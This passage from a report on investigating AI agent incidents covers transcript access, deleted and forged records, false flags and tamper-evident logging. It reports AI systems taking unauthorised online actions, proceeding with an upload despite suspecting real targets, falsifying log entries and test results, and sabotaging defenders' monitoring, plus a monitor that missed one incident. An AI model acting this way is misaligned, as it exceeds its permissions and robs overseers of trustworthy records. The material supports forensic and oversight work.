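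Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real, then let the model continue from there. At the step where Claude was about to commit to uploading the package, the edits raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the server was live on the public internet. Claude's statements about its situation therefore predicted its actions poorly, and Anthropic now attributes its behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

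These experiments are limited because an edited transcript can't fully recreate the original test and AI graders classified much of the output. Still, they are better evidence of a model's motives than its own explanations, which can also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic found that a new monitor designed to read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

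To repeat such experiments, an investigator needs access to the model as well as the transcript. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant METR had only what the model had written at the time.

### Access on the company's terms

Companies can also control which questions an outside investigator may ask. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, almost all about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded events after 13 July, including the attack on OpenAI's network that led to the discovery. The METR report therefore can't show whether OpenAI should have acted on the warnings in May and June.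 It also doesn't confirm OpenAI's technical report, which METR did not see before publication.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report and allowed METR to quote only 30 excerpts of the models' reasoning word for word. A private version for OpenAI contained more than 100. METR took no payment apart from the free credits, and it states that the report discloses any important removal by OpenAI. It also admits that it knew its treatment of OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure lets readers take this pressure into account.

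The best check on a company's transcripts is a record that the company does not control. In this case, that would mean comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's platform logs, action by action. METR did find that its transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access. The security firm CrowdStrike also validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. Signed logs would not show whether OpenAI had handed over every relevant transcript.

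An outside body can also reduce this dependence by running the test itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the institute was running the test, it could discover and report the incident without waiting for Anthropic to search its records.

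For its own four incidents, Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had. The September agreement runs for eight weeks and may be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of that case.

An investigator with broad access may still be unable to publish much of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust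 its account of what that evidence supports.

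## How records are lost, altered or faked

OpenAI and Anthropic had transcripts to hand over, but an investigator of misuse may find an empty folder, or a file that the suspect has had months to tamper with. Four things can go wrong with a record: the software never made it, someone or something deleted it, someone edited it, or someone planted it to mislead.

Investigators usually need a second record that the suspect does not control to tell whether a record was lost, altered or faked. *HunterAgent* (2026), a system for reconstructing attacks after an intruder has wiped or altered logs, assumes that at least one independent source of data survives. Agents tend to create several such sources. *FALC* (2026), a guide to the evidence that AI systems leave, notes that an agent's use of a tool can produce network traces and log entries as well as the intended result.

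| Other record | Who controls it | What it can show about a suspect transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's server log | The AI company | Whether the session took place, and with what text |
| System and login logs at the target | The victim | Whether a command had the effect described |
| Network logs | A hosting company, internet provider or the victim | Whether the two machines were in contact at that time |
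| Backups and disk snapshots | The machine's owner or a hosting company | An earlier version of the file |
| Operating-system and security logs | Often the suspect | Which programs ran and which files changed |

### Records that never existed

Leaving no record can take no skill, because what gets saved depends on the software. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three programs that run AI models on a user's own computer: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. Murtuza entered the same ten prompts in each on Windows and Linux, shut the machine down normally and searched a copy of the disk. LM Studio saved every prompt and reply. Ollama saved the prompts typed into its own command line, but no replies and no prompts from other programs. llama.cpp, the most basic of the three, left nothing recoverable on disk in one interactive mode, so an examiner would have had to copy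 the computer's working memory while the program was still running.

Ollama did not save prompts from outside programs such as coding agents, so an agent's own transcript may be the only record of the requests it sent to a model through Ollama.

Murtuza suggests that a suspect who chose a program that stores little may be technically sophisticated. The choice is weak evidence of this, since people also choose such programs for privacy or speed.

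According to IRFlow Timeline, newer versions of the ChatGPT desktop app may keep full conversations only on OpenAI's servers and leave just titles and times on the machine. An examiner who finds titles without text should therefore ask OpenAI for the conversations before suspecting the user of deleting them.

Operating systems record which programs have run, so an examiner may notice that someone used an agent often but find no session records. That alone doesn't show whether the records were never saved or have since disappeared.

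### Deletion

Users can delete transcripts, but Claude Code's transcripts also expire automatically, so a missing transcript is poor evidence that the user had something to hide. Removing every trace of a session is much harder because the same information is often stored in several places. IRFlow Timeline lists some of these overlaps. Claude Desktop keeps a separate index that points to Claude Code transcripts, and Codex stores conversation titles separately from the conversations. If an index entry remains but its transcript is missing, an examiner knows which session to look for in a backup or request from the provider.

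Gruber and Hilgert found that when a user deletes a session in OpenClaw, the program only renames the transcript and removes it from the session list. An examiner can still read the full text, and the new filename includes the time of deletion. Transcripts of subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for smaller tasks, often stay on disk too. Gruber and Hilgert did not test how long any of these traces last.

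The file system may still contain traces of a deleted transcript. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on anti-forensics (attempts to hinder an examiner), cites studies that detect deleted files on macOS and removed evidence in the Windows change journal, a running list of changes to files. Such traces can show that a transcript existed and when it disappeared, but not what was in it.

No published test, peer-reviewed or preprint, appears to measure how much of a coding agent's transcript an examiner can recover after deletion. The closest work is by Murtuza, who considers deleted LM Studio chats highly recoverable because of their regular structure. The experiment included deleting some files, but the paper gives no recovery rate. Results would also vary with the hardware, since many solid-state drives clear deleted data on their own. Without such a test, an examiner has little basis for telling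 a court how likely recovery was or what a failure to recover anything means.

Deleted information can also survive in what an agent derived from it, such as a summary. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) gave agents invented secrets, deleted the originals and then asked for them. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, a single question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. Otherwise identical agents that had never seen the secret never produced it. When only separate pieces remained in memory, the models put the secret back together in 62 to 99 percent of cases.

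This test covered agents' memory, not disks or commercial coding agents, but it suggests that a suspect who deletes a conversation may forget to delete the summary. An examiner should look for that summary in a copy of the memory files, because questioning the suspect's agent could change the evidence, and its answer might be a guess.

### Will careful attackers clean up?

Skilled intruders were removing traces long before coding agents existed. *HunterAgent* models its tests on the known habits of particular groups, including the criminal group Wizard Spider, which wipes event logs in batches, and the Russian military group Sandworm, which alters file timestamps. Groups that clean a victim's server this carefully would be unlikely to leave an agent's full record of the intrusion on it. They could also have the agent remove the traces, as the intruder in the Mexican government case tried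 to do.

The main counterargument is that an intruder who deletes the agent's records also loses information the agent needs later. A new session carries over only what the software loads from files. According to Gruber and Hilgert, for example, OpenClaw inserts a long-term memory file into the model's instructions and tells the agent to read the two most recent daily notes. An intruder who deletes these files every day has to explain the network, the stolen passwords and the failed attempts again the next day. The FortiGate attacker depended on written plans and could hardly have worked that way.

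This argument is convincing for plans, instruction files and memory while an operation is under way. It is weaker for old transcripts, which an agent seldom needs once it has a summary, and it fails once the operation is over. An intruder can also keep the files on an encrypted disk at home. The disadvantages of cleaning up therefore give investigators good reason to expect that records exist somewhere, but little reason to expect to find them.

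There is a little experimental evidence on what agents do when not told to clean up. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five state-linked hacking groups in 20 simulated attacks. They report no anti-forensics, although several of the real groups are known for it. In at least two runs, however, the agents sabotaged the defender's monitoring software, which can prevent records from being made. All 20 attacks used the same model and agent software, and a human operator could have given more explicit orders.

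The known cases can't show how often attackers remove their records, because an intruder who removed everything would probably never have become a known case. Some attackers in these cases left their records in place, and at least one tried to remove them. Even in the known cases, some files are missing for unclear reasons. Investigators found VoidLink's plans without the conversation that produced them, and Talos found the French-speaking operator's instruction file without a transcript. Either person may have deleted the conversations, let them expire or never copied them to the server.

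A better estimate would come from machines that police seize for reasons unrelated to agent records, such as a payment trail. Suppose a provider's log lists 40 Claude Code sessions in the two weeks before a seizure, but the laptop holds records of only 12. The other 28 would be too recent for automatic deletion after 30 days to explain their absence. The suspect might have deleted them or run the sessions on a second computer, and the network addresses in the provider's log could help distinguish these cases. Repeating this comparison over many seizures would give a rate that does not depend on which suspects carelessly exposed a server.

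### Edited transcripts and the tools for checking them

*Lab Notes*, a security blogger's test of Claude Code, found that local transcripts have no tamper detection and no append-only mode, which would allow new entries but block changes to old ones. A user can therefore alter a transcript with a text editor.

Making the change consistent with everything else takes more work. In the *Lab Notes* test, one simple request led Claude Code to run 97 commands. A suspect who wanted to hide one of them would also have to remove its result, which later steps may rely on. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* explains that a chain of identifiers links each reply to the message it answers. Removing an entry can break that chain. A patient forger can repair the broken link, but can't edit the provider's log, which may still contain the command's result.

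A broken link is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that someone altered the record. A crash can also damage a file, and an agent may still be writing to a transcript while the examiner copies it.

*Lab Notes* recommends that companies send agents' logs to a protected server and set up alerts for deletions or bulk changes in the agents' folders. Both measures would help if an intruder took over an employee's computer, but not if the intruder used their own laptop.

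Several free tools now collect these files. Wolfert, a security practitioner, wrote one that merges Claude Code and Cursor histories into a single timeline. He advises checking the timeline against other data from the machine, and has tested the tool only on a MacBook. AgentDFIR, an open-source project, copies the records of 12 products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and logs every file it could not read. It then seals the collection so that examiners can detect later changes, though they can't use the seal to detect anything a suspect changed before they arrived.

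AgentDFIR also gives every action one of six statuses. For an examiner who wants to know whether an agent uploaded a customer database, they would work roughly like this:

| Status | What the examiner has |
|---|---|
| Requested | The user's instruction to upload the database |
| Reported | The agent's statement that it did so |
| Observed | A tool call for the upload in the transcript |
| Corroborated | A matching connection in the machine's or network's logs |
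| Contradicted | Logs from the machine that show no upload took place |
| Unknown | Too little evidence either way |

The important step is from "observed" to "corroborated", because a skilfully edited transcript can reach "observed" as easily as a genuine one. A connection that appears in the transcript but not in a log is "contradicted" only if the log would have recorded every connection, which many logs don't do.

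Another function traces each line of an instruction file to the session that wrote it and to what prompted the change. This can matter for intent, because a line in CLAUDE.md that came from a web page the agent had read is much weaker evidence against the user than a line the user dictated.

AgentDFIR includes checks for deleted logs, altered file times and session tampering, but the project publishes no error rates for them. Examiners can use its alerts as leads but still have to confirm them by hand.

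If its citations aren't explicitly linked to preserved records, a language model that reads logs for an examiner can give the right answer and cite nothing that proves it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* tested two models on 64 cases from the saved runs of a banking agent. The models' findings were better supported when the researchers linked each citation label to a record, but renaming the labels alone brought no consistent improvement. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs are not always sufficient evidence.

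### Planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

Attackers planted false clues well before they had language models. On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky on its site Securelist, within days the firm Intezer saw links to Chinese groups and press reports blamed Russia, while parts of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned on 14 February that such a mixture of resemblances might be a false flag, meaning clues intended to frame someone else.

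Kaspersky then found what looked like proof against Lazarus. Many Windows programs contain a Rich header, an undocumented list of the tools that built them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the part that destroys files, was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file Kaspersky had seen.

The researchers doubted that Lazarus was responsible because other details did not fit. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123". North Korea also had little reason to attack a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. The researchers then compared the header with the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft development kit, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that kit was current and contained start-up code specific to Visual Studio 2010.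 The attackers must have copied the header from a Lazarus file.

The attackers also made the mistake of leaving a genuine header in another version of the wiper, which Securelist describes. They apparently built this version in a hurry, less than two hours after the attack began. The build time comes from the file itself and could be false, but someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal the same day, so the attackers can't have built it much later.

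Olympic Destroyer wiped event logs as well. Kaspersky could still reconstruct some of the attackers' movements, because its security software on one hotel computer had been collecting data and the hotel's network gateway had logged connections.

Exposing the forgery removed the strongest evidence against Lazarus but did not show who was responsible, and Kaspersky's researchers wrote that they had no clear answer. More than two years later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of Russian military intelligence (GRU) and alleged that two of them had developed parts of the malware. These charges are accusations, not court findings. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) added that the GRU unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

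### Why planting has become cheaper

Whoever faked the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer had to understand an undocumented file structure and guess that an analyst would check it. Faking a project plan requires neither, because a coding agent can produce months of schedules, progress reports and design notes in fluent Korean or Farsi within an afternoon. The agent can also write malware that matches the plan, which removes the kind of contradiction that exposed the Olympic Destroyer forgery. Check Point Research tied VoidLink's plans to its source code because the two matched, but a forger could have an agent create such a match on purpose.

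A forger could also stage a session by typing prompts while posing as someone else and having the agent do real work. The transcript would have the correct format and real timestamps and results. Because nobody had edited it, no check for editing would detect the forgery.

A model can't fabricate the records that other people kept at the time. If the plans cover six months, the provider should have six months of requests, and early versions of the files may be in backups or on VirusTotal. An investigator who finds only the documents, all on one exposed server, should trust them less the more they appear to explain. Nobody seems to have found a planted agent record so far, although a successful one would lead to what looked like an ordinary attribution.

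Attack methods are also becoming easier to imitate. In experiments by Balassone and colleagues, agents broke into a simulated company network in all ten attempts, and 55 to 80 percent of the techniques they used there appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone with access to a model could now run a false-flag operation.

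The figures support a narrower conclusion, because a high overlap with one group's profile does not mean that an analyst would pick that group over another. Many techniques appear in several profiles. All five imitations were indistinguishable in the early stages of the attacks, because the agents scanned networks and guessed passwords in the same way. Across the experiments, the agents used only 4 to 34 percent of the relevant techniques in each profile. The more immediate problem for an investigator may be that attacks by different people look alike, even if none of them is trying to frame anyone.

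Surface clues are especially suspect because they are easy to plant. An analyst quoted in Expel's *AI malware*, for example, recognises AI-written malware by its many emojis or its comments in Russian. Deeper analysis is more reliable. Flores, Huq and colleagues find in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* that AI-written copies of known malware make attribution harder but do not defeat sophisticated methods, and that the copies still need an expert to finish them.

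Framing a particular person is harder than imitating a nationality. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that text from a model asked to write like a given author did not evade the methods that forensic linguists use to compare texts. This is reassuring for long documents, but prompts are often only a few words long, which gives an examiner much less to compare. A forger may also not need to imitate anyone if he has another person's genuine records. The intruder in the OALABS case had a web developer's real sessions in his folder and could have left them on a victim's server.

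Attackers plant some text to disrupt the investigator's software. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes a malicious script containing a fake request about nuclear weapons, apparently meant to trigger an AI model's safety filters when an analyst asks the model to examine the file. The same trick could work in a planning file or a transcript. AgentDFIR tries to guard against hostile text by treating everything in a transcript as data, never as instructions, and by neutralising invisible characters before it displays anything. But if the examiner passes the text to a commercial model, its safety filters may still block the analysis.

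## Tamper-evident records and proof in court

An investigator who finds a transcript on a suspect's laptop usually can't tell whether the suspect edited it. Sealing can partly solve this problem by adding cryptographic values to a record so that anyone who checks it later can detect a change. A sealed record is tamper-evident, but the suspect can still alter it. The basic techniques date from the 1990s and require little computing power. How much they help against a suspect depends on where the keys are kept and who wrote the record.

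### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash. If an examiner records a file's hash on Monday and gets the same value on Friday, the file has not changed.

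A log grows one record at a time, so the software that seals it computes a chain in which each hash depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy function shows the principle: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the number of characters in the record, and keep the last three digits. Starting from 0, an invented session with three records gives this chain:

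| Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `open project` | 31 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 012 |
| 2. `upload customers.csv` | 31 × 12 + 20 = 392 | 392 |
| 3. `delete log.txt` | 31 × 392 + 14 = 12,166 | 166 |

Suppose the suspect changes the second record to `read customers.csv`, which has 18 characters. The record's hash should now be 390, but the log still contains 392, so anyone who recalculates it will notice. If the suspect corrects the hash to 390, the third record's hash should then be 104, but the log still contains 166.

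The toy function is easy to cheat, because any other text of 20 characters would leave the second hash at 392. There is no known way to find such a replacement with SHA-256. Real designs also specify exactly how to write each record, because two programs that stored the same fields in a different order would get different hashes.

### Moving the seal out of the suspect's reach

A suspect who controls the whole log can hide the change by replacing the last hash with 104. The chain 012, 390, 104 is then consistent, and no calculation on the log alone will expose the change. The suspect can also delete records from the end. Without the third record, the chain 012, 392 is still valid.

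Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited or deleted an entry at ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. The chain also failed to expose forks, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people.

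One remedy is to deposit the latest hash with an outside party. If a timestamping service received 166 at noon, neither the rewritten chain, which ends in 104, nor the shortened one, which ends in 392, will match it. The service receives only a hash, so the deposit reveals nothing about the session. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that keeps an agent's log on a separate server, and acknowledges that only such a deposit can expose a complete rewrite by someone with privileged access to that server.

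Records made since the last deposit can still be rewritten, so the interval between deposits matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues deposit one hash on a public blockchain for every 100 actions. At one action per second, a record could be rewritten for up to 100 seconds. They estimate that deposits for 100,000 actions would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone they trust. A provider that expects to deal with police and courts could more simply use an established timestamping service.

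Another remedy is to keep the signing key off the suspect's machine. The holder of a private key can sign a hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the suspect's machine holds the private key, the suspect can rewrite the chain and sign it again. A separate server can hold the key instead and sign each hash as it arrives. But the server must keep a record of what it has already signed, or the suspect could submit a rewritten chain and get valid signatures for it.

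*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how a machine can protect its existing log entries from forgery by an attacker who later captures it. The machine computes a check value for each entry with a secret key, derives the next key with a one-way function and deletes the old one. A trusted party keeps a copy of the first key and can derive all the others to check the log. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 finds only the current key and can't derive the earlier keys needed to forge entries 1 to 499. The intruder can still write false entries from then on.

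If an intruder alters some log entries, an examiner will want to know which ones are still intact. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) shows how to extract the unaltered entries, a step it says earlier designs left out.

Erasing keys protects logs on a victim's server much better than logs on a suspect's laptop. In an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey cautions that such logs work only if the machine is "honest when the logs are written". A company may have controlled its server for months before a break-in, but a suspect controlled their own laptop from the start and could have copied the first key before the software erased it.

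### Merkle trees

An outsider checking one record in a chain against a deposited hash has to process every later entry, which is slow for a large log. If the log belongs to a provider, those entries may include other customers' conversations. A Merkle tree lets the provider prove that one record is in the log without disclosing the others.

In a log of four records, A to D, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB and CD, and finally hashes those two values together to get the root. Only the root goes to an outside party. To prove that C is in the log, the provider hands over C, the hash of D and the hash AB. The outsider hashes C, hashes the result together with the hash of D to get CD, then hashes AB and CD together and compares the result with the deposited root.

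A proof for a log of four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of about a million records (2^20), a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

In 2009 Crosby and Wallach developed tree structures that give short proofs of this kind and also show that a later version of a log is consistent with an earlier one. According to *Right to History* (2026), a log of 80 million events needed only about 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency later applied Merkle trees to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Every newly issued certificate goes into a public log, and consistency proofs show that the log has not forked.

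The same method could have let outsiders check whether Claude's text came before the matching Sputnik Africa post. If Anthropic had deposited a Merkle root every day, it could now publish the log entry for that text with a short proof. Anyone could then confirm that the entry was in the log before the post appeared, without seeing any other customer's data.

An inclusion proof does not show that the log's operator has handed over everything relevant. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that an operator could return ten matching entries when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. To rule this out, an investigator would need to search the full log, compare several independent copies, or get the operator's signed statement that the results are complete, though that statement could be false.

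### Attestation and the software that writes the log

A signature identifies the key that signed a record, but the program that used the key may have been a modified version that leaves out incriminating commands. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program was running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how this works on a processor with a protected area, called an enclave:

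1. The processor loads the program into the enclave and computes a measurement, which is a hash of the program.
2. After the program has run, the hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and a hash of the program's input and output.
3. The outsider checks the signature with a certificate from the platform's operator, such as Intel or Amazon, and compares the measurement with that of the published program.

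If everything matches, an unmodified copy of the program produced that output. A related technique uses a separate security chip, the TPM, which, according to *AI Identity* (2026), records the boot sequence and configuration of the whole machine.

Attestation would make it harder to switch off or alter the recorder that produces agent logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest passing every tool call through an attested gateway, so that an outsider could check that the recorder was the published version. They have not built this, and they warn that someone could steal an attestation key or act outside the part of the system that the attestation covers.

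The checking software can have faults too. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports one involving the nonce, a random number that a checker sends to make sure an attestation is new. If the software doesn't check the nonce properly, someone could tamper with a machine and then present an attestation made beforehand.

A provider could in principle refuse to serve agents without a valid attestation. This would stop an attacker from using a modified Claude Code with Anthropic's models, but it would also exclude honest users with older hardware. The attacker could still type commands in another window or switch to an open-weight model.

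### Omissions and false entries

Sealing can't prove that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* shows this with two possible histories. In one, an agent takes actions A and B and records both. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action C but leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, signatures and deposits, so no test that uses only the sealed log can tell the histories apart, however strong the cryptography.

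The paper illustrates the problem with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log verifies and lists three external emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway lists four. These records don't show why the counts differ. A person may have sent the extra email from the same account. If the agent sent it, the agent may have bypassed its own logging, or the log may have lost the entry.

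In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and then made the agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A separate ledger, which recorded the traffic between the agent and the model from outside the agent, exposed the false records in all 28.

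The researchers also found omissions they had not caused. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason. An investigator who found such a gap in a suspect's transcript could mistake it for an attempt to hide something.

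Reading the transcript more carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. Researchers carefully altered 115 records, each in one place. The best of three AI models noticed about half of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unaltered originals. Panels of three human readers noticed 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent. Jurors who saw only the transcript might do no better.

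Comparing the record with the ledger worked much better. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The model provider's own copies of all 708 requests and replies from these runs also matched the ledger byte for byte, so a provider's log can serve as a second record, at least when the provider keeps the full text.

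A provider's log would still not reveal every falsification. The researchers built an agent that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the transcript, so both received the same false result. The ledger revealed the change only because it also recorded programs on the machine, including the code that signalled the test's failure. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents had similarly falsified some entries before anyone could have sealed them, so sealing the transcripts afterwards would have preserved the false entries.

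### Three places to keep the seal

A coding agent's records could carry a seal from the user's machine, an employer's systems or the provider's servers. They compare as follows when the suspect has full control of the machine:

| Place | Can the suspect falsify the sealed record? | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| User's machine | Yes, by changing the software or signing a false record | Prompts, commands and local results |
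| Employer's systems | Not from the laptop alone | Activity that passes through the employer's network or gateway |
| Provider's servers | Not after the request arrives, though the agent can send false results | Prompts, replies and whatever results the agent sends back |

A seal made on the user's machine has some value if the hash went to an outside party early enough. A suspect could not then invent a transcript after an arrest and give it a timestamp from the previous month. Such timestamps would help an innocent user more. If a thief used a translator's stolen login to write phishing emails, the translator's own timestamped records from those weeks would be more credible than a file she produced after police questioned her, though they would not rule out a second computer.

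*Cryptographic Forensics for AI Coding Agent Sessions* presents DEPOSE, a tool that seals Claude Code sessions with a hash chain, signatures and outside timestamps. A separate program checks the result. DEPOSE can package a session afterwards or record certain risky commands just before they run. The post acknowledges that packaging a session afterwards can't prove that the original file was complete. A suspect could also edit the transcript before sealing it.

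An employer's log is most useful against an employee, or against an intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop but not the server that keeps the log. It doesn't help against an attacker who uses a private machine at home, as many attackers in this report's known cases may have done. The employer may also have a reason to hide its own mistakes, so its log would be more convincing if it deposited the hashes outside the company.

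For most investigations of misuse, the provider's servers are the best of the three places to keep records. The suspect can't edit the provider's log, and the provider already has the prompts and replies. The provider could still change its own records, for example to support an attribution it has already published. Daily deposits of a Merkle root would greatly reduce that risk at little cost. They would not show who was using a stolen account, what happened on the suspect's machine or what the suspect asked another company's model.

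### Designs and draft standards

Few agents have any of these protections. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use simple log files that a malicious tool can overwrite.

The intruder in the Mexican government case had no reason to switch on sealing, even though it would have added little time, storage or expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action for their full system, mostly with simulated work. Every hundredth action took about 30 milliseconds because the software also had to prepare a deposit. At those rates, sealing all 5,317 commands from the intrusions would have taken about two seconds and 2.7 megabytes, and cost 12 cents in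 deposit fees.

In Figuera's design, Sello, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log, so the design does not rely on the agent or its operator. Creating a receipt takes a median of 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to the log, and each receipt is 467 bytes. Figuera acknowledges that no service has adopted Sello yet and that an agent can avoid leaving receipts by not calling participating services.

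Sello would help owners check their own agents more than it would help police. In a misuse case the agent's owner is often the suspect, and only the owner can decrypt the receipts. An investigator who had the agent's access token could still see which services had issued receipts. But someone who breaks into a server through a security flaw may never make an authorised request that produces a receipt.

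Several proposals would standardise agent logs through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Many are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and the IETF does not endorse. *AGTP-LOG* (IETF, 2026) would have the log's operator sign each entry, so the agent could not forge its own history. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes independently held records that could withstand court scrutiny without the agent operator's cooperation.

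In *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the whole previous record, and the record that closes a session contains a hash of the chain. For deployments with stronger identity checks, the draft recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log. It also requires agents to record a refusal before any action takes place, because someone could add a refusal afterwards to make a safeguard look effective.

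Sharif's draft protects privacy by storing hashes of prompts and results in place of their text. An investigator could use such a log to confirm a transcript found elsewhere, but could not read the commands from the log alone. The protection is weaker for short, predictable commands, because an investigator can hash likely commands until one matches.

The draft lets an operator replace a record with a marker, called a tombstone, that contains the old record's hash. This keeps the rest of the chain usable, but a suspect who runs the log could erase an incriminating record the same way and cite privacy as the reason. *aiAuthZ* uses a neater method. It computes the chain over hashes of the content, so an operator can erase the content without breaking the chain, and the chain records the erasure.

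Formal standards are also being developed. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a draft adopted by an IETF working group requires tamper-evident audit records, and the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026. The IETF draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but omit details an investigator would want, such as the recipient of an email.

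### What a court asks for

In US federal courts, the party that offers a transcript as evidence must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that party to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the transcript is what the party claims it is. This standard is fairly low, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the transcript genuine and leaves the jury to decide whether to believe it.

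The claim matters as much as the file. "This is a copy of a file from the defendant's laptop" is much easier to support than "the defendant typed these prompts". Rule 901 allows several kinds of support, and a prosecutor could combine them:

| Type of support | How it might apply to a session transcript |
|---|---|
| A witness with knowledge | The owner of a hijacked server describes copying the intruder's folder |
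| Distinctive contents | The prompts mention a home address or an unpublished project |
| Evidence about a process or system, under Rule 901(b)(9) | An engineer explains how the agent writes transcripts and why the result is accurate |

Known faults in an agent's software would matter for the last type. A defence lawyer could point to SWE-agent's missing replies and ask whether the defendant's agent has a similar problem. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. It cites an October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the evidence rules. The memo warned that repealing Rule 901(b)(9) could cause problems for simple machine-generated evidence.

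Rule 902 lists evidence that needs no live witness to authenticate it. Since December 2017 it has included two kinds of electronic evidence, each supported by a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces accurate results. A provider's server log could qualify. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file when a digital identification process, usually a hash comparison, shows that the copy matches the original. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

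For a seized laptop, an examiner would copy the disk, hash both the original and the copy, and certify that the hashes match. This shows that the copy is exact, but not that the transcript on the disk is true. If the suspect had edited the transcript a week before the seizure, the hashes would still match. A hash deposited during the session would be better evidence that the transcript is true, but the examiner would have to rely on someone else having deposited it.

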